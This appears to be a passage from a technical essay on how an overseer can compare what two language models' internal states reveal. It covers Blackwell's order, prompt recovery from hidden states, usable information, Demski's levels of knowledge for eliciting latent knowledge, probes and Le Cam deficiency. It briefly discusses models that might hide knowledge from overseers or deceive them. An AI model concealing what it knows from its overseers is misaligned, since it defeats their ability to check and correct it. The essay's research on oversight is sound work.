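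Nikolaou and colleagues tested it on six language models. They ran 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, computer code and other text through each model and compared the internal states at the last position, which took about 5 billion comparisons. They counted two states as identical if they were less than 0.000001 apart, and found no identical pairs. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, the closest two states were 0.62 apart. In its first layer they were 0.001 apart, still a thousand times the threshold.

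A harder test started from the ten prompts whose internal states were closest together. The researchers extended each prompt with every token in the vocabulary and compared every pair of results, more than 343 billion per model. They tested two models this way, GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B, and again found no collisions. These tests still cover a tiny sample of the possible prompts, since even single-token prompts form over 34 billion pairs with Gemma's vocabulary.

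### Recovering the prompt in practice

A kernel that recovers the prompt may exist even if no one can compute it. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore built an algorithm, SIPIT, that reads the internal states at every position of one layer. The state at the first position depends only on the first token, so SIPIT tries candidate tokens until one reproduces that state. It keeps this token and repeats the search at each later position. The number of trials is at most the prompt length times the vocabulary size, and SIPIT uses gradients to try likely candidates first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's internal states, in 28 seconds per prompt on average. Trying candidates in random order took over an hour.

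Using SIPIT to recover the prompt from one model's internal states, then running the second model on that prompt, gives a working kernel from the first model's states to the second's. This requires the first model's states at all positions. The last state alone also determines the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from that state to future work.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used a different search on the last layer of GPT-2 Small. Their method adjusts a continuous vector until it reproduces the observed internal state, then picks a nearby token. It recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly, and 97.5% with twice as many steps and five times as many candidate tokens. Most errors involved very common tokens such as "the" and the comma, whose vectors are close to many others. Names and technical terms were easier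 to recover. The errors reflect a weak search, since SIPIT recovered all 100 prompts in a set where the larger search recovered 96. They are easy to detect without the original text because a wrong token fails to reproduce the internal state and disturbs every later position.

### What breaks the tie

The tie depends on both networks receiving the same input and on the overseer reading their internal states exactly. Rounding those states is the simplest way to break the tie. von Strauss rounded the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 8 bits (256 levels) and found no collisions in a sample drawn from 100,000 texts. With 4 bits (16 levels), 1,713 pairs of prompts collided, mostly in the deeper layers. His rounding scheme was crude, and a better one might have produced fewer collisions. Rounding the weights instead produces a slightly different network whose activations can still be precise.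 Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in models with 4-bit weights.

Merging prompts loses information only if the prompts support different posteriors. When merging does lose information, two networks may become incomparable because they may merge different prompts. Suppose that after rounding, the trained network in the guard example no longer distinguishes "Nothing to report" from "Alarm tested", and the untrained one no longer distinguishes "Camera flickered" from "Alarm tested". With "gone" as the reference state, the trained network's likelihood ratios are 2 and 1/3, and the untrained network's are 7/3 and 3/7. Neither network's range of ratios contains the other's, so neither network dominates. The untrained network is now better for some decisions only because of where the rounding boundaries fell.

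Random noise can have a similar effect. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that SIPIT still succeeds if the noise at each position is less than half the distance between the closest candidates. Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so it always leaves some doubt about the prompt. How much it matters depends on how far apart a network's internal states are. But multiplying a layer's activations by ten and dividing the weights applied to them by ten would make the network ten times as resistant to noise of a fixed size without changing its behavior. A comparison based on noise therefore needs a rule for setting the scale. For a similar reason, von Strauss divides the distances between internal states by their average size when comparing layers and models.

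The models may no longer be equally informative if an overseer reads only part of each network. In a decoder-only model, the internal state at the fifth token does not depend on later tokens, so an overseer who reads only that position misses the rest of the prompt. Before the first attention step, even the last position holds only its own token. After that step, reading a single layer at the last position is normally enough. With exact arithmetic, even one number would be enough, because a randomly weighted sum of the activations differs between any two prompts with probability one.

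Finally, the two models may have different inputs. If one reads the guard's report and the other reads both the report and the alarm log, the second dominates, even if it was trained badly. If one reads only the report and the other only the log, they may well be incomparable. Blackwell's order works as intended in these cases, but it ranks the models' inputs rather than how the networks process them.

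### Facts stored in the weights and the answer key

A trained model and an untrained one still tie on factual questions, even though only the trained model has learned the facts. Take questions of the form "Is this city the capital of that country?", and let the state of the world be the correct answer, yes or no. As with the logic problems, the prompt determines the correct answer. An unrestricted decoder can recover the question from either network's internal state and look up the answer in a complete list. Since the list supplies the facts, the decoder is always right, whether it reads the trained network, the untrained one or the question itself.

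Blackwell's framework allows this because it assumes that the decision maker knows what each signal implies about the state, which here means knowing every answer. The list could be enormous, since Mistral-7B, one of the models Nikolaou and colleagues tested, has a 32,000-token vocabulary and therefore about 10⁴⁵ possible ten-token prompts. The theorem does not account for the effort of compiling or searching such a list.

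The two models also tie if the overseer asks both of them a single question it can't answer itself, such as whether a new drug is toxic. With the weights and the prompt fixed, each network has only one possible internal state, so its table has a single column and its value is no greater than that of having no signal. The overseer could break the tie by treating the weights as part of the signal. If the drug were toxic, the training data might have been different, and so might the trained model's weights. The trained model's internal state would then carry information about toxicity that the untrained model's would not. But to fill in the table, we would have to know how training would have turned out if the facts had been different.

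Researchers who use probes have met the answer-key problem before. John Hewitt and Percy Liang asked whether an accurate probe shows that a network represents grammar or has "just learned the task." Pimentel and colleagues reply that in terms of information there is no difference, and that we would learn about language from a perfect probe but nothing about the network. Real probes are imperfect, so their results can still differ. Pimentel and colleagues tried to predict parts of speech in eleven languages, using either BERT or simple word vectors that ignore context. They extracted more information from BERT in only five of the languages, although in theory BERT could never have had less. They concluded that researchers should study how easy information is to extract.

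*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows how much of a result can come from a flexible decoder rather than from the network. The experiment used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". One simple procedure for this task starts by working out the order in which the names appear. To test whether a network follows it, the researchers trained a reversible map that picks out a part of the internal state to represent that order. They then replaced this part with the corresponding part from another sentence and checked whether the network's output changed as the procedure predicts. With a flexible non-linear map, it always did, even in untrained networks that could not do the task. With a linear map, the match was close to perfect only in a fully trained model. Limiting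 the decoder can therefore show differences between networks that an unrestricted decoder would miss.

### Recording and understanding

In *The accumulation of knowledge*, a series of posts on the AI Alignment Forum, Flint (2021) asks what it means physically for knowledge to build up inside part of a system. He rejects several candidates in the posts' titles, including mutual information and a resemblance between map and territory. In a related post, he considers Blackwell's order as a formal account of knowledge, through a paper on how merging states of the world affects the order.

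His example is a robot vacuum cleaner. Its owners might want to shut it down if they found it had developed sophisticated knowledge of human psychology, but they would worry much less if it had only recorded data from which someone could work out the same things. Almost any recording of people contains a great deal of information about psychology in principle, so a definition of knowledge has to separate the two cases.

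Blackwell's order doesn't separate them in the way Flint needs. Any understanding the robot computes from its recordings is a garbling of them, so the recordings are at least as valuable in every decision problem. If that understanding discards any useful detail, the robot that merely records ranks strictly higher. An untrained language model resembles the recording robot, since its internal state preserves the prompt without processing it in any useful way.

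Flint suspects that knowledge involves choosing which information to keep. A physical agent has limited memory, so it must discard some of what it observes, and it should keep what will be useful for many goals. The order can compare two such selections because each is a garbling of the same observations. But he concludes that this helps only a little, and that we still can't tell whether the vacuum cleaner is learning about psychology or just storing data. One commenter doubted that it was progress at all, arguing that every piece of information is useful for some decision, so considering all decisions won't pick out the relevant information. The commenter added that one could narrow the range of goals or limit computation, but that the same changes would work for Shannon's measures.

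Paxton claims more for Flint's discussion than Flint did. Paxton's survey says it provides a "principled, objective-independent criterion" for evaluating what an AI system knows, and adds that a better representation is less of a garbling of the truth. By that criterion, an untrained network that preserves its prompt is as good as any trained network reading the same text. Paxton's proposal to test language models for dominance with probes is more promising than the criterion itself, because a probe is a decoder of limited power.

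## Information that a limited decoder can use

The result that networks which keep the whole prompt are equally informative assumes an unrestricted decoder, which no overseer has. With a limited decoder, these networks can differ in informativeness, but part of Blackwell's theorem no longer holds, and the ranking of two models depends on how the decoder is limited.

### Predictive V-information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure how much a signal improves the predictions of a limited reader. They start from a *predictive family* V, the set of prediction rules the reader may use. Each rule f turns a signal x into a probability f[x](s) for every state s. It also has a prediction f[∅] for when there is no signal. The reader's uncertainty about the state S is the lowest average log loss that any rule in the family can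 reach, with and without the signal X:

H_V(S | X) = inf over f in V of E[-log₂ f[X](S)]

H_V(S | ∅) = inf over f in V of E[-log₂ f[∅](S)]

The *predictive V-information*, or usable information, is the difference:

I_V(X → S) = H_V(S | ∅) - H_V(S | X).

The family V must include rules that make the same prediction whatever the signal is. Otherwise a signal could have negative usable information. If V contains every possible rule, the formula gives ordinary mutual information.

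In practice, researchers train one model with the input and one without it, then compare their log losses on fresh data. In *Data Checklist*, Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) did this for SNLI, a dataset in which each pair of sentences has a label for how the second relates to the first. With the small language model T5-base as the family, the pairs contained 0.969 bits of usable information about the label. The words that both sentences shared contained 0.289 bits by themselves, which suggests that a model can partly predict the labels without understanding the sentences. Xu and colleagues prove that such estimates converge as the sample grows, but richer families generally need more data.

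Their main example is an encrypted message. Suppose the vault's guard writes a long report each night that is right 90% of the time about whether the diamond is there, and encrypts it with a public key. If the diamond is equally likely to be there or missing, the report carries about 0.53 bits of information about it. The encrypted version carries the same mutual information, because someone with unlimited time could decrypt it. But a reader who cannot break the code can only predict even odds, so the usable information is about zero. Decrypting the report raises the usable information to about 0.53 bits.

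The *data processing inequality* says that processing a signal cannot increase its information about anything else. Usable information violates this inequality when a reader cannot decrypt a message. Decryption is a kernel because it acts on the encrypted text without using the state of the world, so the plain text is a garbling of the encrypted text. Yet the plain text is more useful to this reader. Xu and colleagues say that computation can create usable information, while Zhang and colleagues prefer to say that processing only makes existing information more usable. Both descriptions fit the example, and the inequality still holds for mutual information.

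Usable information, or V-information, is the value of a signal in one particular decision problem. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, consider a decision maker who must use rules from a given family and whose payoff is the logarithm of the probability they gave to the truth. They prove that the changes to a signal that maximize its usable information also maximize the decision maker's best expected payoff. V-information therefore has the same weakness as mutual information, in that another kind of decision may reverse its ranking of signals.

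### Dominance relative to a class of decoders

We have to compare models across all decision problems, while limiting the decoder, to recover Blackwell's standard. We adapted the definition and proof here from Blackwell's, and they do not come from Xu and colleagues.

Let D be a class of decoders. In any decision problem, the D-value of a model is the best average payoff that a decoder in D can achieve using the model's internal state. Model A *dominates model B relative to D* if A's D-value is at least as high as B's in every decision problem.

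Changing the class of decoders can reverse the ranking. Suppose one file contains a plain-text estimate that is right 74% of the time, and another contains the correct answer in encrypted form. The first file dominates for readers who cannot break the code, but the second does for those who can.

One half of Blackwell's theorem survives. Let P and Q be the experiments of A and B, and suppose that

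1. some kernel K turns P into Q, so that Q = PK, and
2. for every decoder d in D that reads B's state, applying K and then d is a decoder in D that reads A's state.

Then A dominates B relative to D. To prove this, take any decoder d in D for B. Someone with A can apply K and then d, which gives the same average payoff by the calculation in Blackwell's proof. This combined rule is also in D, so the best decoder in D for A does at least as well as d.

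The second condition fails for the encrypted report because the reader cannot decrypt it and then read it. The condition holds if the kernels are linear maps and the decoders are linear probes, since a linear probe applied after a linear map is still a linear probe. It also holds if both run in *polynomial time*, meaning their running time grows no faster than some power of the input's length. It fails for a fixed budget of, say, a million steps, because K may use up the budget before d starts. We can still compare the models if we give A's decoder extra time to run K. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) do similar accounting in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. When they relate a dataset to a transformed version of it, they add the transformation's running time and program length to the observer's.

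Akdemir (2025), in *Approximate Computation via Le Cam Simulability*, extends this half of the theorem to imperfect imitation. If a polynomial-time kernel can imitate B's signal from A's to within a small error, a decision maker with A does worse than one with B by at most that error, for payoffs between 0 and 1. Akdemir also claims that the decision rule for A runs in polynomial time, but the proof builds that rule by running the kernel and then B's rule, so it establishes the claim only if B's rule also runs in polynomial time.

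Almudévar and Ortega (2026) prove a related result for neural networks in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*. If a family is closed under composition and its rules can map each of two internal states to the other without loss, the two states are equally useful for any task whose answer the input determines. They also compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers, none of them transformers, by *stitching*, which means training a simple map from one network's internal state to another's and running the second network's remaining layers on the result. Stitching often worked better in one direction than in the other, as expected when one state has lost information that the other keeps. Many pairs also supported similar classification accuracy even though neither state could reproduce the other well, so a failed attempt to simulate B's whole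 state from A does not show that A is worse for the decisions at hand.

### When the converse holds

A can dominate B relative to D even when no allowed kernel can simulate B's state from A's. In an extreme case, D contains only decoders that ignore the state and always take the same action. Every model then dominates every other, but no such decoder can reproduce an informative signal.

The converse holds under two conditions, at least with finitely many signals and deterministic decoders. The decision maker must be able to use B's entire signal as the name of an action and to choose at random among the allowed decoders. Blackwell's separating argument then still works, because the behaviours that allowed decoders can achieve with A form a closed convex set. So if A dominates B, some random mixture of allowed decoders turns P into Q.

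For a neural network, the condition on B's signal is hard to meet because it requires a decision maker who can respond differently to every internal state. A yes-or-no probe sorts the states into only two groups. Akdemir does not prove a converse for polynomial-time kernels.

van Rooyen (2026), in *Beyond Blackwell*, proves one for a different kind of restriction. There, the limit applies to the decision maker's *strategy*, meaning the probability of each action in each state of the world. A lender might, for example, have to make decisions that are equally accurate for men and women. Adding noise to a signal and then deciding gives the same strategy as deciding from the noisy signal, so one is allowed whenever the other is. The data processing inequality therefore survives. The converse also requires that the allowed rules form a convex set and stay allowed when someone processes their outputs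 further. In it, B is compared with A after each signal has passed through a filter that makes it comply with the restriction.

Restrictions of this kind can make a signal much less useful. In van Rooyen's example, using 10% as an illustrative error rate, one signal is wrong 10% of the time for both groups. A second signal is always right for one group and wrong 20% of the time for the other. Both allow 90% accuracy overall. But if the error rates must be equal across groups, the second signal becomes useless, and its accuracy falls to 50%.

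A limit on computation differs from a limit on strategy. Someone with the plain text and someone with the encrypted text may both want to follow the same strategy, but only the person with the plain text can carry it out. Van Rooyen leaves computational limits to future work.

### Two random bits

Two models with identical information can become incomparable. For example, suppose the state of the world is two independent fair coin flips, each recorded as 0 or 1. Model A's internal state contains both bits. Model B's contains the first bit and the *exclusive-or* of the two, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match.

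With unrestricted decoders, the two models' states are equally informative. A's state determines the exclusive-or, and B's state determines the second bit, which is the exclusive-or of the two numbers B stores.

Now suppose the overseer asks only yes-or-no questions and uses linear probes, with weights w₁ and w₂ on the two stored numbers. The best possible accuracies are as follows.

| Question | A, linear probe | B, linear probe | Either model, any decoder |
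|---|---|---|---|
| First bit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second bit | 1 | 3/4 | 1 |
| Exclusive-or | 3/4 | 1 | 1 |

To read the exclusive-or from A without error, a probe would need sums above the threshold at (0, 1) and (1, 0), but not at (0, 0) or (1, 1). Each pair of sums has the same total, w₁ + w₂, so if both sums in the first pair are above the threshold, at least one in the second pair must be too. The probe therefore gets at least one of the four equally likely combinations wrong, which limits its accuracy to 3/4. It can reach 3/4 by answering "different" unless both bits are 0. The same argument applies to reading the second bit from B.

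With linear probes, neither model dominates the other. An overseer who wants to know whether the bits differ should choose B, and one who wants the second bit should choose A. The models are equally informative again if the probe also receives the product of the two stored numbers, because the exclusive-or of x and y equals x + y - 2xy.

Usable information gives a more extreme answer than accuracy, because it can be zero even when a linear probe guesses better than chance. Logistic regression, a common linear probe, turns the weighted sum into a probability. Its best prediction of the exclusive-or from A is 1/2 for all four combinations, because weights that raise the probability of "different" at (0, 1) and (1, 0) raise it even more at (1, 1), where that answer is wrong. A therefore contains 0 usable bits about the exclusive-or. A linear threshold, however, improves the accuracy of a guess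 from 1/2 to 3/4.

Linear probes also fail van Rooyen's condition on further processing. A linear classifier with four possible outputs can identify both of A's bits exactly, by computing a weighted sum for each combination and choosing the largest. Merging the four outputs into two pairs then gives the exclusive-or of the bits, which no single yes-or-no linear probe can compute. So the apparent limit on A depends on whether the overseer may do a trivial calculation on the probe's output.

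Language models seem to store some exclusive-ors in a form that linear probes can read. In LLaMA-2-13B, an older model from Meta, a linear probe can tell whether a sentence has exactly one of two unrelated features, starting with "Alice" and containing "not". When the model's weights are randomly shuffled, a probe's accuracy is no better than the 3/4 it could get by combining the two features linearly.

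### Demski's three levels of knowledge

The alignment researcher Abram Demski has proposed three levels of knowledge for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem that the vault example comes from. The levels differ in how much work it takes to get an answer from the model's internal activity.

The broadest level is *probabilistic knowledge*, which includes everything an unlimited reasoner could infer from the model's activity. If a model represents the arrangement of a row of dominoes, it counts as knowing how they will fall, even if it never worked that out. Comparing models at this level amounts to Blackwell's comparison with unrestricted decoders, so an untrained network that preserves its prompt counts as knowing as much as a trained one.

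*Computationally accessible knowledge* includes only what someone could feasibly extract. Demski compares owning a book about a very fast sorting algorithm with owning an encrypted copy. Someone with the readable book can look up the algorithm to speed up a program, but the encrypted copy doesn't help.

He makes this precise with *L-knowledge*. Take a fact with a yes-or-no answer and a program that reads the record of the model's computation in a given situation. The program outputs two bits. The first says whether it can settle the question in this situation, and if so, the second gives the answer. The program must be right whenever it claims to be able to answer. If its length is K and its running time is T, the model has L-knowledge of the fact in this situation when the first bit is "yes" and

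K + log T < L.

With logarithms to base 2, adding one bit to the program raises the score as much as doubling the running time. A 1,000-bit program that runs for about a billion steps scores about 1,030.

The first output bit stops the definition from being trivial. Without it, either a very short program that always answers "yes" or one that always answers "no" would be right in any single situation, so the model would count as knowing everything. A program can still recognize one situation and give a memorized answer, but it has to be long enough to describe that situation, and L-knowledge takes that length into account.

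L-knowledge requires never being wrong. In the vault example, A's signals are right 90% of the time but never make the diamond's location certain, so they give no L-knowledge at any L. C's "gone" signal does give L-knowledge, because it proves a theft. Demski mentions a relaxed version of the requirement that would tolerate some errors but does not develop it.

L-knowledge also separates trained language models from untrained ones. A program can imitate a trained model's internal state from an untrained model's by recovering the prompt and running the trained model on it, but then the program has to contain the trained model. For 8 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each, that takes 128 billion bits. Running time adds little, only about 60 bits for 10¹⁸ steps. Imitating the untrained model's state from the trained model's takes a much shorter program, if the program can run the network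 whose state it reads. It recovers the prompt and runs an untrained network, whose random weights a short program can regenerate from a seed. An overseer with a moderate L can therefore get nearly everything the untrained model offers from the trained one, but not the reverse. The 128 billion bits are an upper limit, since Finzi and colleagues point out that storing weights directly can greatly overstate the information in them.

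The most demanding level is *knowledge of knowledge*. Demski imagines someone who believes that water is made of tiny demons, but whose predictions all agree with ordinary chemistry. A slightly different version of this person could report the correct chemistry, so in one sense they know it, but they do not know that they know it. Demski suggests that deceiving someone requires this level of knowledge, because a deceiver has to know that they could tell the truth. He has no formal definition of it, and Blackwell's order would not supply one even with limited decoders, because it concerns what a reader can learn from the model's state, not what the model can recognize about itself.

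### When the probe learns the task itself

An accurate probe may only have learned the task itself. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Alongside the real task, such as labelling parts of speech, they train the probe on a *control task* that assigns each word an arbitrary label. The representation should contain nothing about these labels, so the probe has to memorize them. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

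Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy. They also found that probes on one layer of ELMo, an early language model, were about as accurate as probes on a random representation but much more selective.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges this check's assumption that accuracy on a control task depends only on the probe. In its experiments, replacing the trained model with a random one substantially lowered that accuracy. Memorizing arbitrary labels must therefore also depend on the representation, perhaps because some representations make words easier to tell apart. Subtracting the control score would then remove part of the model's contribution along with the probe's. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reports that a rival check by Pimentel and colleagues is almost equivalent to control tasks, both in theory and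 in experiments.

Researchers now design controls around specific shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will help the model succeed when inserted into another run. Early states help more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The paper therefore compares each probe with a control that can use only the success rate at each position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed this control.

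*Excess Separability* (2026) points out that a failed linear probe shows only that the property is not linearly readable at that place in the network. The property may still be readable elsewhere, or by a stronger decoder.

The objection that a probe may learn the task by itself is less serious for comparing two models than for explaining one. If the overseer uses the same class of decoders for both models, the probe can learn the task with either. If it still does better with one model, that model's internal states are more useful to decoders of that class, even if neither model has "understood" the task. However, a powerful probe may get everything right with both models and hide the difference between them. With limited training data, a probe may also do better on one model only because its states are easier to memorize, and that advantage could disappear with more data.

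*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends testing whether a model uses the information a probe finds by removing or changing that information and checking whether the model's later computations change as expected. Whether the model uses the information matters for ELK because ELK's informal definition of knowledge requires the model to act on a fact in order to predict better. A decoder-based comparison may therefore count information as knowledge when this definition would not.

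### Which decoders should count?

Linear probes are popular partly because they are easy to train. They also detect linearly readable information, which a neural network can use with little further work because its next layer usually starts by taking weighted sums. Similarly, according to *Use and usability* (2026), neuroscientists often call information "explicit" if the brain could plausibly extract it in one more stage of processing. A complicated enough decoder could identify objects from the activity of the retina, but few people would conclude that the retina recognizes objects.

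This argument supports using simple decoders, but not linear ones in particular. In the two-bit example, allowing the decoder one multiplication removes the difference between the models. Almudévar and Ortega call the choice of decoder family a "crucial design freedom" because it lets users decide what similarity should mean for their purpose. But it also lets someone who wants a particular result look for a family that produces it.

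Finzi and colleagues let the observer use any program that runs within a time limit, rather than a particular type of decoder. They look for the program that minimizes the sum of its own length and the average number of bits needed to encode the data with it. They call the best program's length *epiplexity* and the average encoding length *time-bounded entropy*. Encrypted data and the output of a good pseudorandom generator look almost entirely random to any polynomial-time observer, whatever its architecture. Allowing any program within a time limit is less arbitrary than choosing linear probes, and counting program length penalizes decoders that store the answers, much as L-knowledge does. But someone still has to set the time limit, and the measure describes how much structure data contains, not which decisions that structure would help with.

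No class of decoders seems right for every purpose, but the purpose can narrow the choice. An overseer who is deciding which model to use should include the decoders they can train and run with their data and computing power. The resulting ranking matters in practice, though it may change when they get better tools. An overseer who wants to be sure a model is not hiding anything should include more powerful decoders too, although this makes models harder to tell apart. Demski argues that, for safety, crediting a model with too much knowledge does little harm, whereas missing something it knows could be dangerous. He also admits that L-knowledge might miss some of what a model knows.

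## How far one model falls short of simulating another

A very small change can break exact dominance. Suppose Model A dominates Model B, and B then acquires one extra kind of internal state, which occurs in one theft in a million and never while the diamond is in the vault. A no longer dominates B, because B's new state proves that a theft has happened and none of A's states can. Few overseers would face a decision in which this difference matters.

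In 1964 the statistician Lucien Le Cam proposed a measure, called *deficiency*, of how far one experiment falls short of simulating another. Deficiency rises by at most 0.000001 when B gains its rare signal.

### Le Cam's deficiency

Deficiency is defined using the *total variation distance* between two probability distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of signals. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities for each signal. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same signal.

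To imitate Q from P, choose a kernel K and compare PK with Q separately in each state of the world. The deficiency is the error in the worst state, for the kernel that makes this error smallest:

δ(P, Q) = min over K of max over s of TV((PK)(s, ·), Q(s, ·)).

It is zero exactly when Q is a garbling of P. With finite tables, finding it is still a linear program.

C never gives a false "gone", so the best imitation of C from A outputs "present" whenever A does. When A outputs "gone", the imitation outputs "gone" with some probability b. If the diamond is there, the imitation gives a false "gone" with probability 0.1b, compared with 0 for C. If the diamond is missing, it outputs "gone" with probability 0.9b, compared with 0.5 for C. The errors are therefore 0.1b and 0.5 - 0.9b, which are equal at b = 0.5, where both are 0.05. Raising b from there increases the first error, and lowering it increases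 the second, so the deficiency is 0.05.

To imitate A from C, we keep every "gone" and change each "present" to "gone" with probability a. The errors are a - 0.1 if the diamond is there and 0.4 - 0.5a if it isn't. They are equal at a = 1/3, where both are about 0.233. The same method gives the other entries for the original three models.

| Model the overseer has | Error imitating A | Error imitating B | Error imitating C |
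|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.16 | 0 | 0.13 |
| C | 0.233 | 0.073 | 0 |

A and C are incomparable in Blackwell's order, but the table shows that A comes much closer to replacing C than C does to replacing A.

### What the error costs

Suppose all payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Then, by Le Cam's bound, someone with P loses at most δ(P, Q) compared with someone who has Q in any decision problem. The proof reuses the imitation argument from Blackwell's theorem. In each state, imitating Q's signal instead of observing it changes the probability of any set of signals by at most δ(P, Q), so it lowers the average payoff by at most that much.

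The bound can't be improved, because the deficiency equals the largest loss over all decision problems with payoffs between 0 and 1 (Wang 2026, *Complementary Information Sources*). In the vault example, the guessing game reaches the bound in both directions. If the prior probability of a theft is 1/10, guessing is worth 0.95 with C and 0.9 with A, a difference of 0.05. If the prior is 2/3, guessing is worth 0.9 with A and 2/3 with C, a difference of 0.233.

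For other payoffs, the bound is the deficiency multiplied by the difference between the best and worst payoffs. The payoffs for the alarm ranged from -19 to 1, so A could be at most 20 × 0.05 = 1 worse than C. The actual difference was 0.25. If the best and worst outcomes of a decision differ by $10 million, a deficiency of 0.05 allows an average loss of up to $500,000. An overseer who worries about catastrophes therefore needs a much smaller deficiency than one who is sorting email.

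The error in the worst state also bounds the average error under any prior. If the overseer is sure that the odds are even, they can choose the kernel that minimizes the average error over the two states. The error in imitating C from A falls to about 0.028, and the error in imitating A from C falls to 0.175. These smaller bounds are not guaranteed to hold if thefts turn out to be rarer or more common.

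Errors can add up over a series of replacements. If each of ten new models imitates its predecessor with an error of 0.01, the last might fall short of the first by as much as 0.1. Checking each new model only against the previous one could miss a gradual loss of knowledge.

An overseer may also keep several old models and choose one after learning what the decision is. Suppose the diamond may be genuine, missing or swapped for a copy. One old model reveals only whether it is missing, and another reveals only whether it is a copy. A new model reveals one of these two facts at random and shows which one it is revealing. Each old model is worse than the new one for some decisions, but an overseer who can choose the better old model for each decision never does worse than with the new one.

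Wang proves that if a set of models can replace a new model in this way, some fixed lottery over the set dominates the new model, provided the overseer sees which model the lottery picked. If no lottery dominates the new model, the smallest error in imitating it from a lottery equals the most the overseer could lose by doing without the new model, again for payoffs between 0 and 1.

Papers name the direction of deficiency differently. Wang calls the error in imitating Q from P the deficiency of P relative to Q. Darrin, Formont and colleagues (2024), in *When is an Embedder More Promising than Another?*, call it the deficiency of Q relative to P, and one of their footnotes reverses their own definition. It is safer to check which experiment the kernel takes as input than to rely on the order of the symbols.

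### Ranking embedding models

Darrin and colleagues came closest to ranking real models by deficiency. They compared *embedders*, models that turn a text or a molecule into a list of numbers for use in other tasks. They treated each embedder as an experiment and the input as the state of the world. A classification task is then any rule, possibly random, that assigns labels to inputs.

Embedder U can simulate embedder V exactly if and only if, on every classification task, the best classifier using U has an error rate no higher than the best one using V. When the simulation is imperfect, the deficiency measures how far U falls short of simulating V. If the deficiency, averaged over inputs, is at most ε, then U's error rate exceeds V's by at most ε on every task. The converse bound is looser. If U's error rate never exceeds V's by more than ε, the deficiency is at most 2ε times the number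 of classes.

These results are hard to apply directly because Darrin and colleagues could not estimate the deficiency from a sample of embeddings. Total variation also ignores how close a wrong output is to the right one. An ordinary embedder gives each input a single list of numbers, so an imitation that is always off by a millionth in one number has an error of 1. But if the kernel is unrestricted, two embedders that both preserve the whole input still have zero deficiency in both directions.

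The researchers therefore used a substitute called *information sufficiency*, which measures how much U's embedding helps to predict V's. It is much like usable information, with V's embedding as the target. They estimated it as follows.

1. Fit a mixture of Gaussian distributions to V's embeddings without using U, and record the average log loss.
2. Train a small neural network that reads U's embedding of an input and outputs a Gaussian mixture for V's embedding of the same input. Record its average log loss.
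3. Subtract the second loss from the first and divide by the number of dimensions in V's embedding. Without this division, targets with more dimensions get higher values.

An embedder's score is its median information sufficiency over the other embedders in the pool. The calculation needs no labelled data, and the researchers ran it for 45 language models in under six hours on a single GPU.

They then compared the scores with performance on real tasks using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. For 34 text embedders, the correlation with average performance on 56 tasks from a public leaderboard was 0.90. For 28 molecular embedders and 31 tasks about how the body absorbs, processes and reacts to drugs, it was 0.94. They also tested some simpler ways to rank the models.

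| Ranking by | Correlation, 56 language tasks | Correlation, 31 molecular tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Information sufficiency | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Squared error in predicting other embeddings (lowest first) | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Number of embedding dimensions | 0.62 | -0.47 |
| Model size | 0.41 | -0.01 |

The score is clearly a better guide than model size to which embedder to try first. But most of its success does not depend on the Gaussian mixtures, since ordinary squared error did almost as well.

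### How much the ranking depends on the method

This ranking depends on the limits on the kernel. If the Gaussian mixtures could fit any distribution, information sufficiency before the division by dimensions would equal the mutual information between the two embeddings. Mutual information is the same in both directions, so it can't show which model could replace the other. For example, if B's signal is A's with random swaps, then at even odds each signal carries about 0.28 bits about the other, even though A can imitate B perfectly and B imitates A with an error of 0.16.

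With limited kernels, the two directions can differ, and the score can also distinguish trained models from untrained ones. The molecular pool included an untrained network. The trained models that scored below it all did worse than it on the drug tasks, and all but one of the models that scored above it did better. This is evidence that the score tracks how accessible the information is, which a score with unrestricted kernels would not reflect.

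However, a high information sufficiency score does not guarantee any limit on the overseer's losses. If a trained kernel imitates V's signal with a known total variation error, the deficiency is at most that error, even if a better kernel exists. Information sufficiency is only a proxy for the deficiency, and Darrin and colleagues do not derive such a limit from it. The best text embedder scored 0.59, but we can't tell from this score how much worse than another embedder it could be at some task.

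The score also depends on which other models are in the pool. When the researchers tested smaller pools, they needed about 15 text embedders for the correlation with task performance to reach 0.8, but only a few models for molecules. Using the median limits the effect of many similar models, but a large enough group of them would still change the scores.

A more serious problem for an overseer is that information held by only one model does not raise that model's score, because it would not help predict the other models' embeddings. Two molecular models that use three-dimensional structure scored highly and were also among the hardest for other models to predict. This suggests that they hold information the others lack, but their scores reflect only how well they predict the others. Another model, trained for tasks involving one enzyme, scored poorly, but a chemist studying that enzyme might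 still prefer it.

How well the scores predict performance also depends on the inputs used to compute them. Scores computed on Amazon product reviews predicted performance on sentiment tasks much better than scores computed on news articles did. This dependence is reasonable if the overseer knows what kind of input to expect, but it makes the ranking less general than the theorem behind it.

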